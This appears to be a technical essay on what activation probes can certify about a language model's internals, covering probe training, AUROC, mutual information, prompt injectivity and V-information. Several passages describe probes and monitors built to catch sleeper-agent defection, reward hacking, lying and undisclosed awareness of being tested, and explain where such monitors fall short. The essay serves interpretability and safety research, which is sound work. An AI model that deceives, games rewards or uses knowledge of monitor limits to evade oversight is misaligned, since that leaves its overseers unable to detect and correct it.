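# Present or Usable: What a Probe Can Certify About a Model's Internals

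## What a probe is and what it is asked to certify

A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside a neural network as input and predicts some property of what the network is processing, such as the tense of a sentence or whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. It does not change how the network runs. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes to image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. Unlike a thermometer that comes already calibrated, a probe has to learn from labelled examples how to turn the network's numbers into an answer, so a good result may be due partly to the network and partly to the probe.

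Much of the early work on probes was basic research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recounts how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued what language models encode, from syntactic categories to sentence length. By 2026 AI companies were using probes for safety, and a high score could count as evidence that a user meant harm or that a model was deceiving someone. A score used this way supports a certificate, which is a written claim about a model's internals together with the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds.

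### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is several thousand in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer has two main parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, so the vector for "bank" can take in information from the word "river" just before it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations on that input.

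Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to that vector, and the running total is the residual stream. If *h* with subscript ℓ stands for the stream after layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vectors plus everything that attention modules and MLPs have added so far, so information from an early layer can remain in the stream long after the last component that uses it. Barez and colleagues call this information "leftover", and it is one reason a probe can find things that the rest of the network doesn't use.

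### Making a linear probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure for a working probe at Google DeepMind that flags requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The team starts by labelling attack prompts 1 and harmless prompts 0. The harmless prompts need careful selection, because a defender asking how an exploit works sounds much like an attacker asking the same thing. The team therefore trains on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks, alongside more ordinary material. If the attack prompts were all long and the harmless ones short, training could produce a probe that detects length rather than attacks.

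The developers then run the model on every prompt and store the activations from a single layer. Kramár and colleagues take one from the middle of the model. A prompt of *n* tokens yields *n* vectors, and the simplest way to get one score per prompt is to average them into a single vector *x*. A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where *w* holds one weight for each of the *d* numbers, *b* is a constant, and the function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so that *p* can serve as the probability that the label is 1. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far *x* lies along it.

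Fitting *w* and *b* to the labelled examples is logistic regression. Training adjusts them to minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex for a linear probe, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

Anthropic built its "defection probes" differently, from pairs of short texts. In each pair, a model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and it answers yes in one text and no in the other. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of texts. A developer can also replace the linear formula with a small neural network, or let the probe learn which tokens to weight most. These decisions determine the probe family V, the set of functions that training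 can choose from. For example, all linear classifiers on one layer form one family, and all two-layer networks of a given size form a larger one.

The last step is to test the probe on held-out data. When *d* is several thousand and there are only a few hundred examples, a linear probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly even if they were assigned at random, so its score on the training data is nearly meaningless. Kramár and colleagues use non-overlapping sets of prompts for training, validation and testing. They use the validation set to choose a threshold, the value of *p* above which the system acts. They also draw the test prompts from different distributions, so that good test results can't be due to tuning the threshold on the same kind of data.

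### Scores

Accuracy is the share of labels that a probe gets right. It is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are attacks. A probe that labels every request harmless is 99% accurate. A probe that catches 8 of the attacks and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 harmless requests is more useful, but it is only 89.9% accurate.

The probe's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 10%, and its false-negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses, here 20%. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but makes the probe miss more attacks. Even a modest false-positive rate can give the people who review alarms more false ones than they can handle. In this example, 99 of the 107 alarms are false.

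AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a probe's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless requests score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ordering, it does not change with how rare attacks are, so an operator cannot use it to work out how many of the alarms will be false.

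Neither accuracy nor AUROC registers how much confidence a probe places in its answers. For that one needs units of information. The entropy of a label *Y* is the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the activations:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A label that is yes or no with equal chance has an entropy of 1 bit. A label that is yes one time in a hundred has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, since a guess of "no" is nearly always right. Cross-entropy is the matching cost for an actual predictor. For each example, take the probability *q* that the probe gave to the correct label, compute −log₂ *q*, and average over the examples. (Software usually works with natural logarithms; dividing its figure by 0.693 gives bits.) For a fair yes-or-no label the costs look like this:

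| Probability given to the correct label | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 50% (guessing) | 1 bit |
| 0.51 every time | 100% | 0.97 bits |
| 0.9 every time | 100% | 0.15 bits |
| 0.9 on nine labels in ten, 0.1 on the tenth | 90% | 0.47 bits |

A probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 every time removes 0.85 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. One that gives it 0.51 every time removes almost none, though its accuracy is also perfect. Confident mistakes incur a large penalty, 6.6 bits for a single example on which the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.01.

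### Present, usable, used

When a probe scores well on held-out data, people may conclude that the information is "in there". They mean at least three things by that, and the differences are easiest to see in examples outside neural networks.

A city water office receives a letter in Georgian reporting a burst main on Mill Street, but the clerk at the front desk reads only English.

The report is *present* in the letter because some procedure can recover it from the marks on the page. It would be present even if the sender had written in cipher, as long as the message could in principle be worked out. Whether the report is *usable* depends on who is reading, so a claim that it is usable has to name the reader. The clerk can do nothing with it, but a colleague upstairs who grew up in Tbilisi can read it in ten seconds.

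Whether the office *used* the letter depends on what the office did. Suppose the clerk put it in a drawer, and a repair crew went out because a passing driver had telephoned. The crew would have gone even if the letter had been about a parking fine. An auditor who knows Georgian and later opens the drawer can correctly say that the office had the information, but not that the office acted on it. Conversely, if the clerk reads Georgian and the auditor does not, the clerk may have sent the crew out because of the letter, even though the auditor finds nothing of interest in the file.

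Information is present in a network's activations if some function, however complex, can recover it. Mutual information captures this sense of "present". It is Claude Shannon's measure of how much can be learned about one variable from another, given unlimited computation. Alain and Bengio illustrate its limits with the example of a lion on the savannah. Whether an image shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and a printout of the image file's raw bytes contains that bit just as the picture does, but a person on the savannah would be helped only by the picture.

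Information is usable if a probe from a stated family can recover it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* why the family has to be fixed in advance and kept simple. A complicated enough function could compute the answer itself, so its success would show little more than that the input contained the necessary information and the network had not destroyed it. Their examples of acceptable families include linear functions, the value of a single neuron, and two-layer networks of limited size. The model's later layers have their own family of functions, which may not be able to extract the same information as a probe.

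A model uses a piece of information if changing it inside the model changes what the model does. Li and colleagues describe a simple case in which information is present but unused. The activations consist of two blocks of numbers, with the property of interest in one block, and the rest of the network takes input only from the other. A probe on all the activations would find the property, but altering it would not affect the output. They contrast this with a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the sentiment of the text, and the network wrote negative text when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. A later paper questioned how much the neuron contributes to prediction, but the experiment is the right kind of test because it intervenes on the information, which a probe never does.

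### Who relies on probes, and for which claim

The largest deployments are misuse filters. Kramár and colleagues report that probes against cyber misuse now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions activation classifiers that the company added for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production-grade filter whose first stage is a linear probe and whose second is a heavier combination of a probe and a separate classifier. Much of the appeal is that a probe adds only its own arithmetic, since the model already has to compute its activations to answer.

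A misuse filter needs a signal that is usable by its particular probe on the traffic it will receive. If the probe reliably separates attacks from ordinary requests, the filter works whether or not the model's later layers use that signal. Barez and colleagues make this argument for detection in general.

The claim tends to be stronger when a probe monitors for deception or other misconduct. Anthropic made its defection probes for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then to pursue a harmful hidden goal. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a task to collect the reward,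 and published the work as *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). The word "know" makes a claim about the model, but a detector's score alone supports only the narrower claim that a reader of the activations can tell cheating from honest work.

Audits of hidden knowledge require the most from a probe, because their purpose is to find out what a model knows but does not disclose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool used in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors looked, among other things, for signs that the model thought it was being tested but did not say so in its text. The tool uses a language model to describe activations in plain English. Language models are a far more expressive class of probe than linear classifiers, which makes it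 harder to tell how much of a description comes from the activations and how much from the language model that wrote it.

Barez and colleagues list early detection, triage and audits for encoded sensitive information as proper uses of probes. They consider it improper to judge a model's alignment or safety from probing results.

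## Stating the claim, and why presence alone certifies little

Suppose a probe separates attack prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The team that built it might report that a monitor can detect attacks, that the model computes whether a prompt is an attack, or that the model uses that result when it responds. If the AUROC were 0.5, the team might report that the model cannot distinguish attacks from harmless prompts. These claims need different kinds of evidence, so the first step in certifying anything with a probe is to write down which claim it is meant to support.

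### Four claims and their logical form

Let *X* be the input text, *R* the activations the network computes from it, *Y* a label that is 1 if the input has some property *P* and 0 otherwise, and *V* the probe family.

| Claim | Logical form | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: a monitor can detect P | Some reader in V predicts *Y* from *R* | One working probe |
| Computation: the model has computed P | The best reader in V predicts *Y* better from *R* than from *X* | A comparison with the input |
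| Use: the model acts on P | Changing what *R* carries about P, and nothing else, changes the output | An intervention inside the model |
| Absence: the model lacks P | No reader in V predicts *Y* from *R* better than guessing | An argument that covers all of V |

One probe that works on the stated kind of input proves a detection claim, however many other probes fail. An absence claim is much harder to prove, because it has to hold for every reader in the class and a failed probe rules out only itself. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a probe to try to recover from a model's activations how a route the model had not chosen would have continued. The probe scored 0.020, far below the 0.195 of a baseline that had only the text and the observed choice, but Sion declined to conclude that the model does not represent such routes.

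The comparison in the computation row is a minimum, because someone who says that a model "has computed" P may also mean that P is an intermediate result on the way to the answer, which is harder to show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. Its example is a researcher who finds that a linear probe can recover a concept and reports that the network computes that concept.

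A probe can detect a property that the model's answers do not depend on at all. In an experiment from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered yes on all 1,200 trials and was right on half of them, so its answers on those trials could not have depended on validity. A probe on its activations still reached an AUROC of 0.964 on argument structures that were not in the probe's training data. Some of that score comes from something other than validity, since a probe on activations from the same inputs without their premises reached 0.817.

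### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Researchers often describe probing as finding out how much information activations hold about a property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took that description literally. They studied what the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, reveal about grammatical properties such as a word's part of speech, and proposed that a probe's job is to estimate the mutual information

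$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R).$$

*H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, and *H*(*Y* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for a reader who has the activations and also knows the true probability *p*(*y* | *r*) of each label given each activation vector. In practice nobody knows those probabilities. A probe supplies its own estimates, *q*(*y* | *r*), and its cross-entropy splits into two parts:

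$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y \mid R) + \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid r)\big)\big].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits that the probe pays for using *q* where *p* is correct. It is never negative, so the probe's cross-entropy can overstate the remaining uncertainty but not understate it. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

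$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R).$$

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy *H*(*Y*) of English parts of speech at 3.61 bits, and their best probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on test data. BERT's activations therefore hold at least about 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech. A worse probe with a cross-entropy of 0.60 bits would have given a lower bound of only 3.01 bits. Both bounds would be correct, and the difference of 0.37 bits would come entirely from the worse probe's errors, because the activations are the same.

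A researcher who wants to estimate mutual information should therefore always prefer the probe with the lowest loss on unseen data, however large the probe is. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 multilayer networks for each estimate and kept the best. This went against the common advice to keep probes simple because a powerful one might compute the answer by itself, a worry that also motivates control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between learning the task and revealing what the network encodes. A probe can predict the labels of unseen examples from *R* only if *R* carries information about them, so on their account a probe that has learned the task has also shown that *R* contains the information.

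A weak probe can miss information that is present in a model's activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions from its activations. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, barely better than chance. An attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most, was right 87.98% of the time, but only 28.24% when trained on random labels. A team with only the linear probe could easily have concluded that the activations reveal almost nothing about the final answer.

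### Why activations hold exactly as much as the input

The case for large probes leads to an awkward theorem. It starts from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If *R* is computed from *X* alone, then

$$I(Y;R) \le I(Y;X).$$

Anyone who has *X* can compute *R* from it and then do whatever a reader of *R* would do, so a reader with unlimited computing power can't do better with *R* than with *X*. Alain and Bengio concluded in 2016 that a neural network's later layers therefore never add information about the label, even when they make the label easier to predict.

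Now suppose that the network never turns two different inputs into the same activations. Then some function recovers *X* from *R*, and the inequality also applies in the other direction, with *R* as the starting point:

$$I(Y;X) \le I(Y;R), \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(Y;R) = I(Y;X).$$

The activations hold exactly as much information about any label as the text does. For example, if two of four equally likely prompts are attacks and the text determines which, the text holds 1 bit of information about the label. If the network turns the prompts into four different vectors, a reader with a list of which vector belongs to which prompt can recover the full bit, however jumbled the vectors look. If one attack and one harmless prompt become the same vector, the reader has to guess whenever that vector appears, which is half the time, so only 0.5 bits remain.

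Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs always give different activations. They considered this a mild assumption because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. Their theorem concerns the vector at the last token, the only position with access to the whole prompt.

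The proof fixes two prompts and treats the distance between their final vectors as a function of the network's weights. For the smooth components in these models, such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. The first case is impossible because some weights give the two prompts different final vectors. Random initialisation therefore separates the prompts with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that any finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps preserves the separation.

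They also looked for collisions in six language models and found none among about 5 billion pairs of prompts. Their algorithm, which tries candidate tokens one position at a time, recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from activations to a model's output probabilities.

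The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a small number of collisions with rounding to 4 bits. The theorem therefore describes real models well in ordinary use.

This makes a bare claim of presence nearly worthless as a certificate. Information about whether a request is an attack is present in a well-trained model's activations, but it is equally present in those of a network with random weights, because the theorem holds before training as well as after. The same is true of labels about the model itself. Suppose *Y* records whether a particular model will lie in its next answer. Once the weights are fixed, *Y* depends only on the prompt, apart from random sampling. The prompt therefore holds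 as much Shannon information about whether the model will lie as the model's own activations do, and so do the activations of an unrelated, untrained network. Extracting that information from the prompt or the untrained network would in effect require running the model, but mutual information doesn't measure how much computation extraction takes.

Even linear probes can find a lot of information in untrained networks. In an experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations much better than chance at every layer. But at every layer, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of linear probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

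### Two ways out

Pimentel and colleagues accept the conclusion. Under their definition, they write, looking for syntax in BERT's activations makes little sense, because the answer is known in advance and researchers would learn about language rather than the network from a perfect probe. People presumably care about how easily a reader can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues urge the field to define "ease of extraction" rigorously. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, since a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

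Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show why a definition was needed. A word's identity is recoverable from BERT's activations, so they must hold at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. Yet the estimates of this information were higher for BERT than for fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 with fastText, although the true uncertainty cannot be higher with BERT. They attribute the reversal to limited training data, which means that even the best of 50 large probes partly measured how hard it was to learn to extract the information.

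Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define "Bayesian mutual information" as the amount of information about the labels that a reader with stated prior beliefs and a stated number of labelled examples gains from the activations. This quantity can be negative, and processing the activations can increase it. With very few examples, the reader overfit to BERT's long vectors and predicted worse than if it had ignored them and used only the overall frequency of each label.

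Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, conclude instead that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. A system that gives every sentence a unique serial number preserves as much information as BERT does, so a measure that scores the two equally misses how a network transforms its input. Hewitt and colleagues therefore limit the probe to a stated family of functions V and measure V-information, the information that a probe in that family can extract.

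In the accompanying essay, *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt writes that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". The essay illustrates this idea with boxes that receive hard logic puzzles, each of which asks for true-or-false values for many variables that satisfy a long formula. One box returns the solution with the nonsense words "blep" and "fren" in place of true and false, without saying which is which. Another returns a serial number for each puzzle. Both outputs have the same mutual information with the solution as the puzzle itself. But someone reading the first output only has to work out what two words mean, while someone reading the serial number still has to solve the whole puzzle. Hewitt would say that the first box knows something about the puzzles and the second does not.

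### Applying the answers to the four claims

For a detection claim, the advice to use the best-performing probe is sound. An operator who wants to catch attacks has no reason to prefer a worse probe, unless it takes less compute or handles new kinds of traffic better. The theorem doesn't help here, because it guarantees only that some function recovers the label, and the operator needs one that can be learned from a few thousand examples and run on every request with little compute.

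Mutual information can't support a claim that a network computes P, because the activations never carry more information about P than the input does. Hewitt's criterion can, since it compares how well the same family of probes does with and without the network's processing. But it is too lenient on its own, because even an untrained network can meet it. When Alain and Bengio put linear probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the random layers alone cut the error from 8% to 2%. A claim that *training* led a network to compute P therefore needs a comparison with an untrained copy as well as with the input.

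The result of the comparison also depends on V, which Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave open. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose a way to narrow the choice. Applying an invertible linear map and a shift to a model's final-layer activations leaves its behavior unchanged if the output weights are adjusted to match. Lee and Kondor argue that this change of coordinates should not affect what a probe family can detect. They prove that among finite-dimensional linear spaces of continuous functions, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this condition. Linear probes are the degree-1 case. The criterion doesn't determine the degree, which can matter a great deal. On a task about agreement between tokens, degree-2 probes raised AUROC by 17 to 20 percentage points over linear ones.

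Neither answer establishes the use claim, as Hewitt acknowledges. He argues that because other people adapt a foundation model for many purposes, it is worth knowing what information they could extract from it, even if the original model ignores that information. This is a good defence of basic research, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether a model acts on the belief that it is being tested.

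Interventions can test for use, but they run into a version of the same problem. In one common method, researchers move part of the activations from one input to another and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. To decide which part to move, they first fit a reversible function, called an alignment map, that rearranges the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm for the task it solves. In their experiments, language models with random weights could not complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right name, but they still passed the test perfectly on that task. A claim about use therefore also has to state which alignment maps the researchers allowed.

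An absence claim is hardest to defend under mutual information. On the standard reading, given by Barez and colleagues, a low probe score means that either the information is missing or the probe is not expressive enough. When P is a property of the prompt and the probe has access to the last token's vector, Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem all but rules out missing information. "The model lacks P" is then false whenever the text reveals P, unless the claim is restricted to a limited family of readers, V. Hewitt accepts that limit and treats any probing result as a lower bound on what the network encodes, which a better extraction method may raise. Even a correct absence claim about V leaves open whether the model uses P, because its later layers may compute functions outside V.

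## Measuring what a given reader can extract: V-information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines predictive V-information, which measures how much a limited family of readers, V, can extract about a label from a model's activations. Like Shannon's mutual information, it is the uncertainty about the label without the activations minus the uncertainty with them. But it computes both terms for the best reader in V, while Shannon's measure puts no limit on the reader's computing power.

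### The definition

A reader *f* takes activations *r* and gives each possible label *y* a probability, *f*[*r*](*y*). It must also be able to give probabilities when it receives nothing, an input written ∅. The two uncertainties are

$$H_V(Y) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_V(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big],$$

and the V-information from the activations to the label is their difference:

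$$I_V(R \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid R).$$

Each expectation is a cross-entropy, so *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*) is the lowest cross-entropy that readers in V can reach with the activations, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*), the V-entropy, is the lowest they can reach without them. Each is an infimum (inf), a value that readers in V can approach as closely as one likes, even if none reaches it.

A set of readers V is a predictive family only if it has a property that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If some reader in V gives the probabilities *P* for some input, V must also contain a reader that ignores the activations and gives *P* for every input, including ∅. The linear probe σ(*w*·*x* + *b*) can do this by setting *w* to zero and choosing *b* to give *P*. Without *b* it generally can't, because σ(*w*·*x*) may be 0.9 for some inputs but not for all of them.

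V-information is never negative, because a reader with the activations can always ignore them and make the best guess available without them. It is zero if the activations and the label are independent. Neither guarantee applies to a monitor with fixed weights, because it is a single function whose cross-entropy on new traffic can exceed the entropy of the label.

Any family with an adjustable constant can match the overall frequency of each label, so its V-entropy is the ordinary entropy *H*(*Y*). V-information is then *H*(*Y*) minus the lowest cross-entropy in the family. Pimentel and colleagues calculated the same difference for their best probe in 2020, but treated it as a lower bound on mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues note that ordinary probing already estimates V-information, because training searches V for the best reader and testing measures that reader's cross-entropy.

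Adding functions to such a family can't reduce its V-information. If V contains every function, the best reader gives each label its true probability, and V-information equals mutual information. Some small families give familiar statistics. For example, if the label is a number and V consists of linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, V-information is the *R*² of a linear regression times the variance of the label.

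### Why computation can create usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference from mutual information with an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power can decrypt it, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic. If V is a family of ordinary text classifiers, the encrypted text gives them almost nothing and the plain text gives them a lot. With *t* for decryption and *X* for the encrypted text,

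$$I_V(t(X) \to Y) > I_V(X \to Y) \approx 0.$$

Processing can increase V-information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with V-information, rejects that description because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and V-information has no such theorem. A layer of a network can therefore increase the information available to linear readers, which is what people usually mean when they say that a network has worked something out.

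Xu and colleagues also tested whether V-information can detect differences that mutual information misses. They generated videos of handwritten digits that moved according to fixed rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. When V was a family of image-prediction networks, V-information was higher for frames close together in time, though it fluctuated. An algorithm that used it could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

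*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training data. Its measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. One example is AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. By Shannon's measure it gained almost no information, since the rules and the training algorithm are short and simple.

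V-information also depends on direction. Suppose an activation *r* is −1, 0 or +1 with equal chance, and the label is "yes" only when *r* is 0. A linear reader gets 0 bits about the label from *r*, because "yes" lies between two cases of "no" and any slope in the reader's prediction helps on one side no more than it hurts on the other. In the other direction, a linear reader that receives the label gets 0.92 bits about *r*, the full mutual information. Cryptography depends on much larger asymmetries. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no known efficient algorithm for ordinary computers recovers them from their product.

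### A worked example

Suppose two activations, *a* and *b*, are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label *Y* is their product. A lie has roughly this structure. Let *a* be +1 if a statement is true according to the model's own computations and −1 if false, and let *b* be +1 if the model affirms the statement and −1 if it denies it. Then *Y* is −1 exactly when the model affirms something false or denies something true.

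The two labels are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. A linear reader computes *z* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* and gives the label +1 the probability σ(*z*). Its cost on one example is log₂(1 + e^(−*Yz*)), which is low when *Yz* is large and positive. There are four equally likely cases:

| *a* | *b* | *Y* | *Yz* |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *c* |
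| +1 | −1 | −1 | −*w*₁ + *w*₂ − *c* |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | *w*₁ − *w*₂ − *c* |

The last column adds up to zero whatever the weights are. Because the loss is a convex function of *Yz*, the average loss is at least the loss at the average *Yz*, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. No linear reader can do better than guessing, so V-information is 0 bits.

If a reader may also use the product *ab*, it can set *z* = *k*·*ab*, which gives *Yz* = *k* in all four cases. Its log loss is 0.45 bits for *k* = 1 and 0.01 bits for *k* = 5, and approaches zero as *k* grows. V-information is therefore 1 bit. Mutual information is also 1 bit, because *a* and *b* together determine the label.

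The next layer of the network can compute the product with two neurons. If ReLU(*x*) is *x* for positive *x* and 0 otherwise, then

$$ab = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) - 1.$$

When *a* and *b* are equal, one of the neurons outputs 2 and the total is 1. When they differ, both output 0 and the total is −1. After the layer adds this total to the residual stream, a linear reader can put all its weight on that number.

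| Reader | Bits before the next layer | Bits after it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 |
| Linear, plus the product of *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 |
| Any function (mutual information) | 1 | 1 |

Lee and Kondor ran this test with *a* and *b* mixed into 64 activations. Linear probes had a balanced accuracy of 50.1%, while probes that could also use squares and products of activations reached 100%. They found a weaker effect in safety monitoring, where the aim was to detect responses that either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. This label depends on both whether the request is risky and whether the model refuses. A linear combination of scores for risk and refusal reached an AUROC of 0.906, and adding squares and products of the scores raised it to 0.974. The linear combination did much better than chance, perhaps because risk and refusal are not independent coin tosses in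 real conversations.

### Estimating V-information from a sample

The definition uses averages over every input that could occur, but a developer has only *N* labelled examples. Replacing the true averages with averages over the sample gives the empirical V-information, *Î*ᵥ. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on its error. If every log-probability that readers in V can give lies between −*B* and *B*, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

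$$\big|I_V(R \to Y) - \hat I_V(R \to Y)\big| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{G}_V) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The last term accounts for random variation in which examples are sampled. *B* limits how much any one example can affect the average. If no reader gives a label a probability below 0.01, *B* is 6.64 bits. Setting δ to 0.025 makes the guarantee hold 95% of the time. The term is then 1.14 bits with 1,000 examples, which is more than the entropy of a yes-or-no label, and 0.11 bits with 100,000. The theorem covers the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller, so it is more useful as a guide to how errors scale. Quadrupling the number of examples halves this term.

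The other term depends on the family. *𝒢*ᵥ is the set of log-probability functions that readers in V can produce, and 𝕽 is its Rademacher complexity:

$$\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{G}_V) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f \in V}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \log f[r_i](y_i)\right|\right].$$

To compute the Rademacher complexity of a family of readers, one assigns each example a random sign *s*, +1 or −1, and finds the reader whose log-probabilities most closely match the signs. Because the signs are random, a close match shows only that the family is flexible enough to fit noise.

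The complexity typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, but it is larger for a richer family. If one family's complexity is twice another's at every sample size, it needs four times as many examples to reach the same level. For linear readers of numerical labels, Xu and colleagues derive a bound that depends on the size of the activations, the labels and the weights, but not on how many activations there are. A developer who keeps the weights small can therefore fit a probe to thousands of activations without needing proportionally more examples.

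The empirical quantity in the theorem is computed by fitting and scoring a reader on the same examples, so it tends to be too high. In practice, researchers score the reader on held-out data, as Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) do in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. This estimate tends to be too low, because the trained reader can't be better than the best one in V and is often worse. The shortfall may be hard to judge when V is very large. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measure V-information with a fine-tuned language model and note that training isn't guaranteed to find the best reader in such a large family.

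V-information also falls with overfitting before accuracy does. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the training data, estimated V-information on test data was at its lowest for all four models, while accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. V-information fell first because the models lost confidence in correct labels long before they started to choose wrong ones.

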